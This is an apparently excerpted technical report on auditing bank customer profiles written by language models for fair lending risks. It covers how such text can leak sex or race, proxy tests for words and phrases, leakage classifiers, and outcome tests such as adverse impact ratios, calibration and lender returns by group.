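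Panda and colleagues asked the models outright to guess the asker's gender, which a bank would have no reason to do. They also looked for signs that models assume a gender unprompted. They had three models answer each question normally, and again for a male and for a female asker. The normal answer was slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. Where GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed a man, for instance, the normal answer's average distance was 0.93 from the male version and 0.96 from the female version.

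An instruction to abstain when there was no evidence nearly eliminated the guesses about gender and race, though some guesses about education remained. This worked much better than the instruction to stay neutral in the hospital study. The data-processing inequality explains why it could, since a model can stop guessing when told to but can't remove the clues from a medical history without leaving out part of the history.

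Real records usually fall between these extremes, with clues that are informative about some people and misleading about others. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied such clues in text that people had written themselves. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users stated details such as their age, gender or religion. A language model then inferred each user's gender from the remaining messages, with an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1.

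The average hides a large difference between men and women. The model classified half of the women as men, largely because it treated technical subjects as male. It also failed to identify any user aged 45 or over. Women who matched the model's stereotypes lost their privacy, while the model misdescribed the others. Generated profiles could have both effects, and a single score for a whole set of profiles would not show either.

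### What remains untested on bank profiles

No published study appears to have repeated the name experiment on financial records. Repeating it would mean giving a model the same row under many different names, deleting the names from the profiles, and checking whether a classifier could still recover sex or ethnicity. The German résumés show that this kind of leakage can happen, but not how much would occur in a short English description of someone's spending.

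The studies of customer data also don't show whether a profile can reveal race. The study of Sber's customers tested gender, and the test of the Japanese system on Amazon purchases left out race. Mitsuhashi and colleagues report no leakage test on the bank's own profiles. The evidence that generated text can reveal race when the model is given no race field comes from hospital notes.

No one seems to have measured whether a bank profile makes a protected attribute easier to use than the data row it was written from. The comparison at Sber doesn't show whether it does, because the classifier that performed better had access to fuller statistics than the model that wrote the descriptions. A proper test would give the same scoring model or group of loan officers first the exact row and then the profile written from it. The results might well differ between models and loan officers.

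The name experiment would be the easiest of these for a bank to run because the experimenters assign the names, so the bank wouldn't need to know any customer's real sex or race. The bank would need to know or estimate these to find out what the occupations, addresses and merchants in its profiles reveal.

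## Tests for words and phrases that act as proxies

Before a lender uses a credit model, its staff usually check the variables for proxies. An auditor could check the words in generated profiles the same way, but also has to test the text as a whole, because a profile can pass a word-by-word check and still reveal a customer's sex with near certainty.

### How lenders screen variables now

*The Fair Lending Model* reports interviews in which practitioners described a two-part review. Staff first check the list of variables for protected attributes and for anything without an intuitive link to creditworthiness. They then test whether any of the remaining variables correlate strongly with a protected attribute. Many institutions sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. Red variables may not enter a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship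 to credit. Some firms do much less. One interviewee's firm often skipped statistical testing if a model used ordinary credit data, partly because the firm wasn't sure what it would change.

A yellow variable may have a safer substitute. Skanderson and Ritter (2014), in *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards*, discuss income and location, which can predict default but also correlate with race. They suggest looking for whatever makes the variable predictive and measuring that directly. A lender could replace income with the ratio of debts to income, and location with data on the local economy. The substitute may predict default better. If there is no substitute, the lender has to weigh the variable's contribution to accuracy against the legal risk, and document its reasons.

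Skanderson and Ritter also warn against judging a model by its variables one at a time, because variables that help a group may offset one that hurts it. Judging variables separately can also miss complex proxies, in which each variable looks harmless and only the combination reveals the group.

These checks would work poorly on generated profiles. A reviewer who asks whether a phrase has an intuitive link to creditworthiness will readily approve "careful with money", even if the model uses it mostly for women, as in the previous section's example. A correlation check would do little better with "returned to work after a career break", because the phrase's correlation with sex would be only 0.17 in the earlier example, even though 80% of the customers described that way were women.

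Colored lists need a fixed vocabulary. The Japanese bank's marketing system has about 149 tags, so its staff could review them all and check new ones as they appeared. A model that writes freely can, in any profile, produce a phrase that nobody has reviewed.

### A test for the most revealing value

In November 2026, Nirek Sharma proposed a more exact check, the distributional proxy test, in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works at the online lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

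The test examines one variable and one protected group at a time. The auditor divides the variable's values into regions and calculates the group's share of the people in each. Each category of a variable such as occupation can be a region, while a numeric variable such as income can be split into, say, ten ranges with equal numbers of people. The variable fails if the group's share in any region reaches a threshold, T.

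A fixed threshold, such as 95%, would treat large and small groups differently. To see why, let π be the group's share of the whole population, and let B be how many times more common a value is among members of the group than among everyone else. Statisticians call B the Bayes factor. It measures how strongly the value points to the group:

odds of membership, given the value = B × π / (1 − π)

Converting the odds into a share gives the threshold:

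T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

The auditor chooses B and applies it to every group. Suppose a group makes up 3% of 100,000 applicants, or 3,000 members and 97,000 others. If 19% of the members and 1% of the others have a certain value, B is 19. The value then describes 570 members and 970 others, so the group's share is 37%, which is the threshold for this group at B = 19.

| Group's share of the population | Evidence needed to reach a fixed 95% | Threshold at B = 19 |
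|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 to 1 | 37% |
| 20% | 76 to 1 | 83% |
| 50% | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 to 1 | 98.7% |

With a fixed threshold of 95%, almost nothing would count as a proxy for the smallest group, while fairly weak evidence would be enough for the largest. Fixing B removes this difference, but at 37% most people with the flagged value don't belong to the group. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of the test. A model could learn to treat everyone with the value worse, which would harm the group disproportionately, but someone who guessed from the value that an applicant belonged to the group would usually be wrong.

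The highest share among many regions can also be high by chance, especially when the regions are small. Sharma therefore calculates a lower confidence bound for each region and compares the highest bound with T. If a lender has to estimate its customers' race, errors in the estimates usually pull the shares toward the average, so the threshold needs to be lower.

### What the experiments found

Sharma first tried the test on 10,000 artificial records, 20% of which belonged to the group. At B = 19 the threshold was 0.826. The table gives average results for three kinds of variable, each with a region that indicated membership in the group with a strength of 100 to 1.

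| Where the group is concentrated | Sharma's statistic | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share rises steadily with the value | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| In a pocket in the middle of the range, covering 10% of people | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| In a rare yes-or-no value, covering 1% of people | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The statistic exceeded the threshold in all three cases, while AUC and correlation were high only in the first. The comparison slightly understates what AUC can detect, because Sharma ranked people by the raw value of the variable, which can't pick out a pocket in the middle. A classifier that had learned where the pocket was would have an AUC of about 0.74. For the rare value, even the best possible classifier would reach only about 0.52, because most members of the group don't have that value.

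The test is less reliable near the threshold. When the true strength was exactly 19 to 1, the average statistic was 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74 for the three kinds of variable, so many borderline proxies would pass.

Sharma then applied the test to the 1994 census data in which Weerts and colleagues had examined the categories "husband" and "wife". The test flagged both as proxies for sex, along with work in private households, where 94% of the 242 workers were women. It did not flag being married and living with one's spouse. Men made up 89% of the people in that category, but they were already 67% of the dataset, so the evidence was only 3.8 to 1.

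The results for race show the effect of adjusting for a group's size. No value counted as a proxy for being white, because the threshold was 99.1%. But birth in the Dominican Republic counted as a proxy for the census category "other". Only 20% of the 103 people born there belonged to that category, but this was an unusually high share compared with 0.8% of the whole dataset.

### Adjusting a variable instead of deleting it

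Lenders usually delete a variable that they have identified as a proxy, and lose whatever it contributed to accuracy. Sharma offers an alternative, a feature adjuster. This is a second model that looks at an applicant's other variables and calculates a correction to add to the flagged one:

adjusted value = original value + correction

The adjuster is trained to make corrections that reduce the group's highest share in any region, with a penalty for large corrections. It requires data on people's groups during training but not when the lender scores new applicants.

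On artificial data, every flagged variable passed the test after adjustment. When the variable was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. (Accuracy here means the AUC of a model that predicted an outcome from all the variables.)

Sharma also tried the adjuster on 2018 California census data, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The lowest levels of education were evidence for the category "some other race", at about 3.2 to 1. Sharma set B at 3 for this experiment, so education failed, but it would have passed easily at B = 19. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjuster nearly halved the group's highest share, from 0.29 to 0.16, and kept about three-quarters of education's contribution to the AUC. Adding enough random noise to lower the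 share that far made education useless.

The adjuster calculates its correction from the applicant's other variables, which the credit model also receives. A flexible credit model could therefore learn to calculate the correction and subtract it, restoring the original value. The adjuster makes a single variable less revealing, which is all that Sharma's test checks, but the lender's variables together contain as much information about the group as before.

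### Applying the test to tags and phrases

Tags suit the test well because each is a yes-or-no variable and a large bank has many customers for each. One tag that Mitsuhashi and colleagues list describes planning for assets and inheritance after retirement. If 20% of a bank's customers are over 65, and 90% of those with this tag are, the tag is evidence of 36 to 1 that a customer is over 65, so it fails the test for age. "Education-investing parent" would probably pass the test for sex. If half of a bank's customers were women, and 65% of those with the tag were, the evidence would be less than 2 to 1. In mortgage lending, however, the law also protects families with children, and this tag directly identifies customers as parents.

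To run the test, the bank has to count actual customers. It can't use the language model's estimates of how widely each phrase applies instead, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues don't claim that those estimates are accurate as probabilities.

An auditor can test a phrase in free text the same way, by comparing how often it appears in women's and men's profiles. The next table shows this comparison for four invented examples from earlier sections, assuming equal numbers of women and men.

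| Phrase in the profile | Women | Men | Evidence | Result at B = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name of a women's college | 2% | 0% | Unlimited | Fails |
| "Returned to work after a career break" | 12% | 3% | 4 to 1 | Passes |
| "Nail salon" | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | Passes |
| "Careful with money" | 70% | 30% | 2.3 to 1 | Passes |

The test detects the women's college, which an average measure would miss. This is an advantage for text, where one rare phrase can identify a few customers with certainty.

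But many phrases are too rare to test. If a phrase appeared in only 20 profiles, all of them women's, the lower confidence bound would be about 0.91, below the threshold of 0.95. The phrase would have to appear in about 40 profiles, all of them women's, to fail the test. A language model can also express the same fact in a dozen ways, each of which might appear only a few times. The auditor can group these variants, much as the Japanese system groups similar phrases under one tag, but someone then has to decide which phrases mean the same thing. In the German résumé experiment, gender showed largely in the choice between near-synonyms, so grouping them would have hidden it.

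Lowering B would make the test stricter. At B = 3, the career break and the nail salon would both fail, but so would many ordinary facts about people's jobs and shopping. Lowering B also wouldn't help with weak clues that become strong when they appear together.

### Three phrases that pass

Suppose half of the customers are women, and a phrase appears in 60% of women's profiles and 20% of men's. The phrase is three times as common among women, so 75% of the customers whose profiles contain it are women. This is below the 95% threshold at B = 19, so the phrase passes the test.

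Now suppose that there are three such phrases and that, among women and among men, each appears independently of the others. The evidence multiplies. A profile that contains all three is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as common among women as among men, so there is a 96% chance that the customer is a woman. Here is what happens with 1,000 women and 1,000 men:

| Phrases in the profile | Women | Men | Share who are women |
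|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 512 | 11% |
| One | 288 | 384 | 43% |
| Two | 432 | 96 | 82% |
| All three | 216 | 8 | 96% |

A classifier that counted the phrases would have an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.70 for a single phrase. Of the customers with none of the phrases, 89% are men. Even weaker clues can add up. If eight independent phrases are each only 1.5 times as common among women, the odds that a customer is a woman are about 26 to 1 when all eight appear.

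An auditor can't just multiply the results for separate phrases, because phrases in real profiles are rarely independent. "Devoted parent" and "pays for dance classes" may both come from the same payment, so the second adds little to the first. If three phrases always appeared together, they would provide no more evidence than one of them, and the odds would still be 3 to 1.

Testing combinations directly is impractical. A vocabulary of 1,000 phrases contains about 166 million sets of three, and some would by chance seem to identify women.

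Sharma acknowledges that several variables can each pass the test but together reveal a person's group. Sharma argues that if creditworthiness differs between groups, such combinations are probably essential for predicting it, so lenders should use disparate impact tests to address them. These tests protect US borrowers less now that the CFPB denies that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims. They also don't detect when a lender treats women worse without producing a gap in approval rates, as in the example with the ten rejected women.

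### Testing the whole text

A leakage classifier avoids the problem of combinations because it learns from all the words at once, including which ones tend to appear together. An auditor could run the test on bank profiles as follows:

1. Collect a large sample of generated profiles, together with each customer's protected attribute. If the bank doesn't record the attribute, the auditor has to estimate it, which adds error. Keep the original row for each customer, and a list of everything else that the writing model received.

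2. Divide the customers into a training set and a test set, for instance 80% and 20%. All the profiles written from one customer's record must go into the same set. The same applies to any smaller divisions within the training set that the auditor uses to choose settings.

3. Train at least two classifiers to predict the attribute from the text. One should be simple enough to show which words it relies on, such as a model that counts words. Another should be able to use word order and context. If a particular model will read the profiles later, the auditor should also include a classifier of that type.

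4. Run the finished classifiers on the test set and calculate the AUC. Also count the profiles for which the predicted probability exceeds Sharma's threshold, since an average can hide a few customers whose profiles identify them almost perfectly.

5. Train the same kinds of classifier on the original rows, with the same division of customers, and compare the results.

6. Calculate a confidence interval for each AUC and for the difference between the text and the row.

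The division in the second step matters because a bank may write several profiles of the same person, perhaps one each month. Suppose a customer buys model trains, pays a fencing club and banks from a small island. A classifier trained on her January profile could use these details to match it to her February profile and output the same sex. It would get a high score without having learned anything about how profiles of women differ from profiles of men. Liu and colleagues avoided this by dividing their hospital records by patient. Profiles of people in one household can cause a similar problem if they share an address and a joint account, so it would be safer to keep those on the same side of the division too.

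*Now You See Me Now You Don't* outlines a version of the fourth step that would run while a system is in use. A classifier would estimate the chance that the text came from a member of the group. If that chance exceeded a threshold, a second model would rewrite the text to reveal less about group membership while keeping its meaning. In the example, a profile containing all three phrases would be rewritten because its 96% chance exceeds the 95% threshold. Sharma hasn't tested this, and notes that researchers know little about how well such rewriting preserves meaning when it turns dialect into standard American English.

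### How precise the answer is

The precision of an AUC depends heavily on the size of the smaller group. Mitsuhashi and colleagues predicted wheelchair use from customers' tags and fixed fields. Only 98 of the 3,781 people in the comparison used a wheelchair, and the AUC was 0.705, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.647 to 0.763.

Auditors can calculate such intervals by bootstrapping. They draw customers at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size, then recalculate the AUC. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If customers have more than one profile each, the auditor must draw customers rather than individual profiles, or the interval will be too narrow. Liu and colleagues resampled patients this way 10,000 times.

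The bootstrap doesn't measure how much the result would change if the classifier were trained on different customers. Across the 30 splits that Leininger and colleagues used, the AUC for gender had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 for the three main models. Each test set contained résumés from only six questionnaires, so generating more résumés from the same questionnaires would have done little to make the test more representative.

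### Why compare the text with the row?

Suppose the AUC for predicting sex from the profiles is 0.80. What the auditor should recommend depends on the result for the rows.

If the AUC for the rows is also about 0.80, the profiles reveal about as much about sex as the data the bank already had. As in the hospital study, telling the language model to write neutrally would probably not help, and the bank would have to leave out some of the occupations and merchants. If the AUC for the rows is 0.90, the profiles have lost some information about sex, though their AUC of 0.80 is still a lot of leakage.

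The most worrying result would be an AUC of 0.65 for the rows. If the writing model received only the row, the text can't contain more information about sex than the row does, for the reason given in the previous section. So the writing model either received something else, such as the customer's name, or put into words information from the row that the classifier couldn't otherwise use. The auditor can tell which happened by checking the model's inputs and, if they included a name, generating the profiles again without it.

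The comparison must use the same classifiers and the same customers, or the auditor may be measuring a difference between two methods. The simplest way to do this is to write each row out as a plain list and give it to the same text classifiers. Using their database of traits, Mitsuhashi and colleagues identified 32% of the people in the Amazon data who had moved house, compared with only 8% when a language model read the raw purchase history. Processing the data may have made this attribute easier to use, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because they predicted moves from the database by combining labels with a fixed rule, which flagged more people as movers.

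The difference between the two AUCs also needs its own confidence interval, which the auditor can get by calculating both AUCs on each bootstrap sample. If the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.12, the audit was too small to show whether the text and the row are equally revealing.

### Low and high scores

A low AUC may mean only that the classifier was weak or that the relevant information was outside its input. Liu and colleagues found an example in the numerical representations that a language model forms of a patient's notes before it writes a summary. They had trained the model to make race hard to detect in the representation at the final word of its input. A simple classifier using this representation then identified the recorded racial group 20.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and a more flexible classifier did hardly any better.

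But when the researchers used the same model and notes and averaged the representations of all the words in the input, the simple classifier was right about 32% of the time. An auditor who tested only the final word would have concluded that the information about race was gone.

An auditor can check a classifier by planting a known signal in a copy of the data. For example, the auditor could add a harmless phrase to 60% of women's profiles and 20% of men's, then see whether the AUC rises. If the classifier misses the planted phrase, its failure to find other differences is weak evidence that none exist. Passing this check doesn't prove that the classifier would find subtler patterns, such as differences in sentence structure.

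A high AUC shows that someone could infer the attribute, but the leakage classifier was trained to infer it, whereas a credit model is trained to predict default. Weerts and colleagues point out that a credit model is unlikely to use a proxy that doesn't help it predict default. It may also ignore a proxy that does help, if the data contain more informative variables and the training penalizes complexity.

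The words that the leakage classifier relies on tell the auditor which ones to change when testing whether the credit model uses them.

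## Tests of outcomes by group

Most fair lending tests compare how often different groups of people get loans, what they pay for them, and how often they repay them, without using the model's inputs. An auditor can therefore run these tests as easily on a lender that uses generated profiles as on one that uses tables. But the same lender can pass one test and fail another, and none of the tests can identify which phrase in a profile caused a gap between groups.

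### The adverse impact ratio

The adverse impact ratio is a protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. In the district example, the lender approves 56% of group 1 and 74% of group 2, so the ratio is 0.76. Auditors often treat anything below 0.80 as a warning sign, a benchmark from US employment guidelines.

A low ratio can be due to chance. If the lender had approved 28 of 50 people in group 1 and 37 of 50 in group 2, the rates would still be 56% and 74%, but a gap that large would arise about 6% of the time even if the lender treated both groups alike. The practitioners in *The Fair Lending Model* therefore check both whether a gap is statistically significant and whether it is large enough to matter.

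The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 90% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of approval rates is about 0.95, close to parity, yet the lender refuses the first group twice as often.

The ratio's main weakness is that it doesn't account for risk. A low ratio may only mean that more people in one group are likely to default, and a ratio of 1 can hide discrimination, as in the example of the loan officer who rejected ten qualified women.

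### Regression with controls

To compare similar applicants, an auditor can fit a regression:

approval = a + b·G + effects of the controls + error

Here G is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else, and the controls are legitimate factors such as income and late payments. The coefficient b is the gap in outcomes between the two groups among applicants with the same values of the controls. This test would expose the loan officer, who approved all 50 qualified men but only 50 of the 60 qualified women.

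The result depends on the choice of controls. In the district example, b is −18 points with no controls and zero when the auditor controls for district. If the district matters only because it stands in for group membership, controlling for it hides the discrimination. Coots and colleagues point out that an auditor who controls for everything used by any blind model will find that group membership makes no difference. An auditor who controls for too little can instead blame group membership for the effect of a legitimate variable. This is a serious risk with online lenders, because outsiders can't see most of the variables in their models.

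Controlling for a generated profile would hide discrimination in the same way. If a decision depends only on the profile, two people with identical profiles have the same chance of approval. A regression that controlled for the whole text would therefore show no gap in approval rates between men and women, even if the language model worded their profiles differently because of their sex.

Auditors can also misjudge the margin of error for b. The usual formula for it assumes that the outcomes contain random noise. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that most pricing algorithms add none, since they always give the same customer the same price. The regression's errors arise because the auditor's simple regression equation doesn't match the algorithm's formula, and they may be larger for some groups than for others. Huang and Hooker recommend a different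 formula for the margin of error, which can make it wider or narrower.

They tried this on quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with no accidents, in 923 ZIP codes. Even after controlling for local insurance losses and for being in Chicago, they found that every insurer charged more in ZIP codes where at least half of the residents were not white. The difference ranged from 9% to 43%, or $34 to $158 a year. These differences were significant under either formula. But the industry disputes the measure of losses, which isn't specific to each insurer, so the regression may have left out some real differences in risk.

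The formula mattered more for the proxy test described earlier, which compares a variable's coefficient with and without the protected attribute. The auditor fits both models to the same prices, so much of the uncertainty cancels out when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. The usual formula doesn't account for this, and with it the change was not significant for any insurer. With the corrected formula, the coefficient for local risk changed significantly for all 34 insurers, and by more than 10% for 16.

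Huang and Hooker also want to change the burden of proof. In an ordinary test, a company passes if the auditor doesn't find a significant gap, so a small sample makes passing easier. In their version, a company passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within a set tolerance, and fails only if the whole interval lies outside it. Any other result counts as insufficient information.

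Whether an insurer passes can then depend on the tolerance chosen. Applied to prices, the 0.80 benchmark would let a company charge one group up to 25% more than another. Garrison, the insurer with the smallest gap, was well within that limit. It failed only because Huang and Hooker also required the gap to be less than 5% of the average premium.

### Calibration by group

A calibration test compares predicted and actual default rates within each group. An auditor might take borrowers with a predicted risk of about 10%, then check whether about 10% of the women and of the men defaulted. If only 7% of the women defaulted, the model overestimated their risk, and they probably paid too much.

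On this test, the lender in the district example seems to favor group 1. Its blind model underestimates group 1's average default rate by 1.6 points and overestimates group 2's by the same amount. An auditor who looked only at approvals would have concluded the opposite.

Comparing groups' default rates without considering the predicted risks can mislead. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk perfectly and approves anyone below 10%. In one group, it approves 100 people with a 2% risk and 100 with an 8% risk, so 5% of them default on average. In another group, it approves 50 people with a 2% risk and 150 with an 8% risk, so 6.5% default on average. The lender applied the same rule to both groups, but the second group's higher default rate might suggest that it relaxed its standards for them. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality.

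A calibrated model can still disadvantage a group. Suppose half of the women who apply have a 5% risk of default and the other half have a 15% risk, and the model predicts 10% for all of them. Its predictions for women are right on average, but a lender that approves only people below 8% would reject every woman, including the half whose actual risk is 5%. Generated profiles could cause this if the language model omitted useful details, such as a good payment record, more often for women than for men.

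Calibration tests also require repayment data, which lenders have only for the people they approved. The ten women rejected by the loan officer would not appear in the data.

### The profit test

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the profitability of a lender's loans to different groups. If interest rates accurately reflect risk, profitability should be about the same for each group. Higher profits on loans to women would suggest that the lender charges women too much for their risk.

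The usual measure of profit is the annual internal rate of return. A lender that gets back $1,083 a year after lending $1,000 has earned 8.3%. When borrowers repay monthly, the rate of return is the yearly interest rate at which the payments the lender actually received would exactly pay off the loan.

Coots and colleagues ran this test on 79,251 three-year personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. Software made all the platform's approval and pricing decisions. The platform gave the researchers every variable in its risk model, along with borrowers' monthly payments. It had estimated borrowers' race from their names and addresses, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), and their sex from their first names.

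| Borrowers | Average interest rate (APR) | Share who defaulted | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

Returns on loans to Hispanic and Asian borrowers also fall within the range for white borrowers. Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers, but not high enough to offset their higher default rate. Women defaulted less often than men but paid nearly the same rates. An auditor who compared only interest rates would conclude that the platform disadvantaged Black borrowers and treated men and women almost equally, but the returns suggest otherwise.

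Loans to men and Black borrowers had lower returns even though these groups were among the riskiest and the platform's own target returns for them were among the highest. Lenders may want higher returns on riskier loans, so differences in risk do not explain the gaps. Coots and colleagues also considered whether these borrowers were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. Using 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, they estimated returns as if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested, and found similar gaps.

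The most likely explanation is that the platform misjudged risk. The researchers trained a blind model as a stand-in for the platform's own. It noticeably underestimated risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women, but was about right for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform's prices fit this pattern, since among people who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

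Adding race and sex to the model corrected its predictions for every group. The model's AUC for predicting default barely rose, from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that monitored only overall accuracy would hardly have noticed the original errors. If lenders used the corrected model, which US law forbids, approval rates would rise by about 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 0.5 points for men and 3 points for Black applicants. Average interest rates would rise by 0.3 points for men and 0.8 points for Black borrowers.

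A profit test can't detect discrimination in approvals. If a lender rejected half of its qualified Black applicants at random and charged the others fair rates, its returns would be equal across groups. Returns also depend on events the platform could not have predicted, such as the pandemic, which began while borrowers were still repaying these loans and may have affected some groups' finances more than others'. Mistakes in the estimates of race may have made the racial gaps look smaller than they were. The audit covered only one platform, although Coots and colleagues cite studies that found similar errors in ordinary credit scores.

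Lenders might also earn more from some groups because those groups are willing to pay more. This would count as discrimination under the profit test, and Coots and colleagues think it should, because US courts have rejected market forces as a justification for unequal loan terms.

### When the input is text

To run these tests, an auditor needs each applicant's group, the lender's decision and, for calibration and profit, whether the applicant repaid. The auditor needs the same data whether the lender's model read a table or a paragraph. Tripathy and Buckmann, for example, used a regression with controls to confirm that approval rates were equal in their mortgage experiment.

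Outcome tests can also show whether adding text widens a gap between groups. Lee and Nwankwo (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, had language models predict housing placements for a nonprofit's clients. When they added summaries of outreach workers' notes, a model trained for the task became more accurate and its error rates differed less between groups. A lender could make the same comparison by deciding on past applications twice, once from the tabular data and once from the profiles.

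If women's approval rate were six points lower with the profiles than without them, the lender would know it had a problem but not why. The cause could be a mention of a career break or a word such as "devoted", or the profiles might omit facts that had helped women. To find out, the lender would have to change the text and run the decisions again.

A lender also has to wait three years to see how a three-year loan turns out, and by then it may have replaced the language model and the prompt. If a bank uses profiles only for marketing, as the Japanese bank does, there may be no loan decision or repayment to test.

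Profiles can affect how a lender treats people before it makes a decision. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had teams of language models judge 24,000 simulated loan applications. The models in each team played roles that included a credit analyst, a risk officer and an advocate for the borrower. The researchers varied details such as the applicant's university while keeping income and loan size the same.

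Applicants who had been laid off had approval rates 0.6 to 7.9 points lower than those with no break in income, depending on the model and type of loan. The models also requested further investigation of laid-off applicants more often, by up to 14.3 points. Approval rates for applicants from minority groups were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than for the majority, but requests for investigation were always more common, by up to 3.2 points. Zhao and colleagues didn't test these differences for statistical significance, and some are tiny. Nobody carried out the requested investigations, but in a real bank such requests could mean more paperwork and delay for people who eventually get the loan. A comparison of approval rates would not show this.

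### Do gaps change with the text format?

Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested ten language models on small loan datasets from Ghana, Germany and the United States, each with between 614 and 1,451 applications. They wrote out each application in several formats, from a plain list to sentences such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan", and asked the models whether the applicant would repay.

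The researchers measured the difference between men's and women's approval rates, and also the equal-opportunity gap, which is the same difference among people who deserved approval according to the data. Some sentence-like formats improved the predictions but widened the gaps, though the pattern varied by country and model. With a plain format of field names and values, the largest equal-opportunity gap was 17 percentage points, for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on the US data.

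This gap could easily be due to chance, because the researchers tested the models on only a fifth of each dataset and most applicants were men. A program that guessed at random had an equal-opportunity gap of 0.35 on the same US data. The gaps of zero are weak evidence of fairness, because many of the models gave nearly everyone the same answer. A model that approves every application is useless for lending but has a perfect adverse impact ratio.

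The study also doesn't test for hidden proxies, because every text stated the applicant's sex. A test for proxies would have to leave that out and check whether the gaps remained. The models are old, and none beat a simple logistic regression when given the data in the plain format. On the US data, many decisions seemed to depend on the application's reference number.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) used one model to reword questions about people's incomes so that they sounded as if Black or white men or women were asking them. A small language model then predicted the incomes from census data. Its accuracy ranged from 60% to 75%, depending on who was supposedly asking. These models are outdated, so the result is weak evidence about what a current model would do with a loan application.

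In a larger test, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*) turned records of 30,000 credit customers into text and asked GPT-4o-mini to predict who would default. The equal-opportunity gap by sex was 0.194, compared with 0.011 for conventional models. This figure probably compares men and women who defaulted, although the researchers define the gap as comparing those who did not. Their other figures imply that GPT-4o-mini correctly classified about 95% of the customers who did not default, too high a share for a gap that large. The gap by age was 0.023, slightly smaller than the conventional models' 0.030.

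Newer models did not necessarily have smaller gaps. Li and colleagues tested four newer models, including GPT-5, on predicting income from the 1994 census data. Without examples, three of the four had larger gaps by sex than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5's gap was 0.316, compared with 0.179 for GPT-4o-mini. More capable models have since replaced all of these. The text given to the models again seems to have included people's sex. These studies therefore show that language models can produce large gaps when they are given someone's sex, but not whether the gaps would persist if the models had to infer it.

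The sample an auditor chooses can also greatly affect the measured gap. Earlier studies had reported smaller gaps on balanced samples, which had equal numbers of men and women and of high and low earners. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced samples of 512 people to random ones, the average equal-opportunity gap rose by about half. Some of this increase may be noise, because a random sample of that size contains only about 20 women with high incomes.

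### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A lender that finds a gap can look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different model or procedure that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap. The idea comes from disparate impact law. In Fagan's example, a new model is less discriminatory if it is as accurate as the old one and approves even one more divorced applicant.

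Most of the practitioners in *The Fair Lending Model* look for a model with a smaller gap between groups by removing one variable at a time and retraining. Several consider this method outdated because complex models have many other variables that can stand in for the one removed. A few lenders instead build thousands of models with different settings and, among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best, choose the one with the smallest gap.

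Lenders disagree about how much accuracy to give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three common standards. An alternative model may be acceptable if its accuracy is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, if it falls within the current model's margin of error, or if it is higher than that of an earlier version the lender was willing to use.

With generated profiles, a lender could search over ways of writing them. It could change the prompt, switch to a fixed template or withhold certain columns from the writing model. For each version, it would write new profiles of the same past applicants, put them through the decision model, and compare accuracy and approval rates. Here are some invented results:

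| How the lender writes the profiles | AUC for default | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Free description of the full row (current method) | 0.700 | 0.78 |
| Fixed template with the full row | 0.702 | 0.81 |
| Free description without merchants | 0.693 | 0.85 |
| Fixed template without merchants or occupation | 0.684 | 0.91 |

A lender unwilling to lose any accuracy could still switch to the template with the full row. If it accepted an AUC loss of up to 0.01, it could leave out the merchants, and if it accepted up to 0.02, it could also leave out the occupation.

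The search for a better prompt would achieve little if the decision model also received the original row, because it would still have the withheld information. A language model may also write a different profile from the same row each time, so the lender should generate several per row before concluding that one prompt is better than another. If the lender tries enough prompts, one will produce a small gap between groups by luck. The lender therefore has to check the chosen prompt on applicants it didn't use in the search.

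Testing 50 versions on 20,000 past applicants would require a million profiles. Based on the Japanese bank's estimate for profiling all its customers, this might cost from a few hundred dollars to about $10,000. Staff time would probably cost more. Many lenders don't let the people who build models see demographic data, so a separate team has to test each version and may be unable to tell the builders why it failed. One lender gives its builders a tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can use it, because someone who tested 150 versions could start to work out the demographic data from the results.

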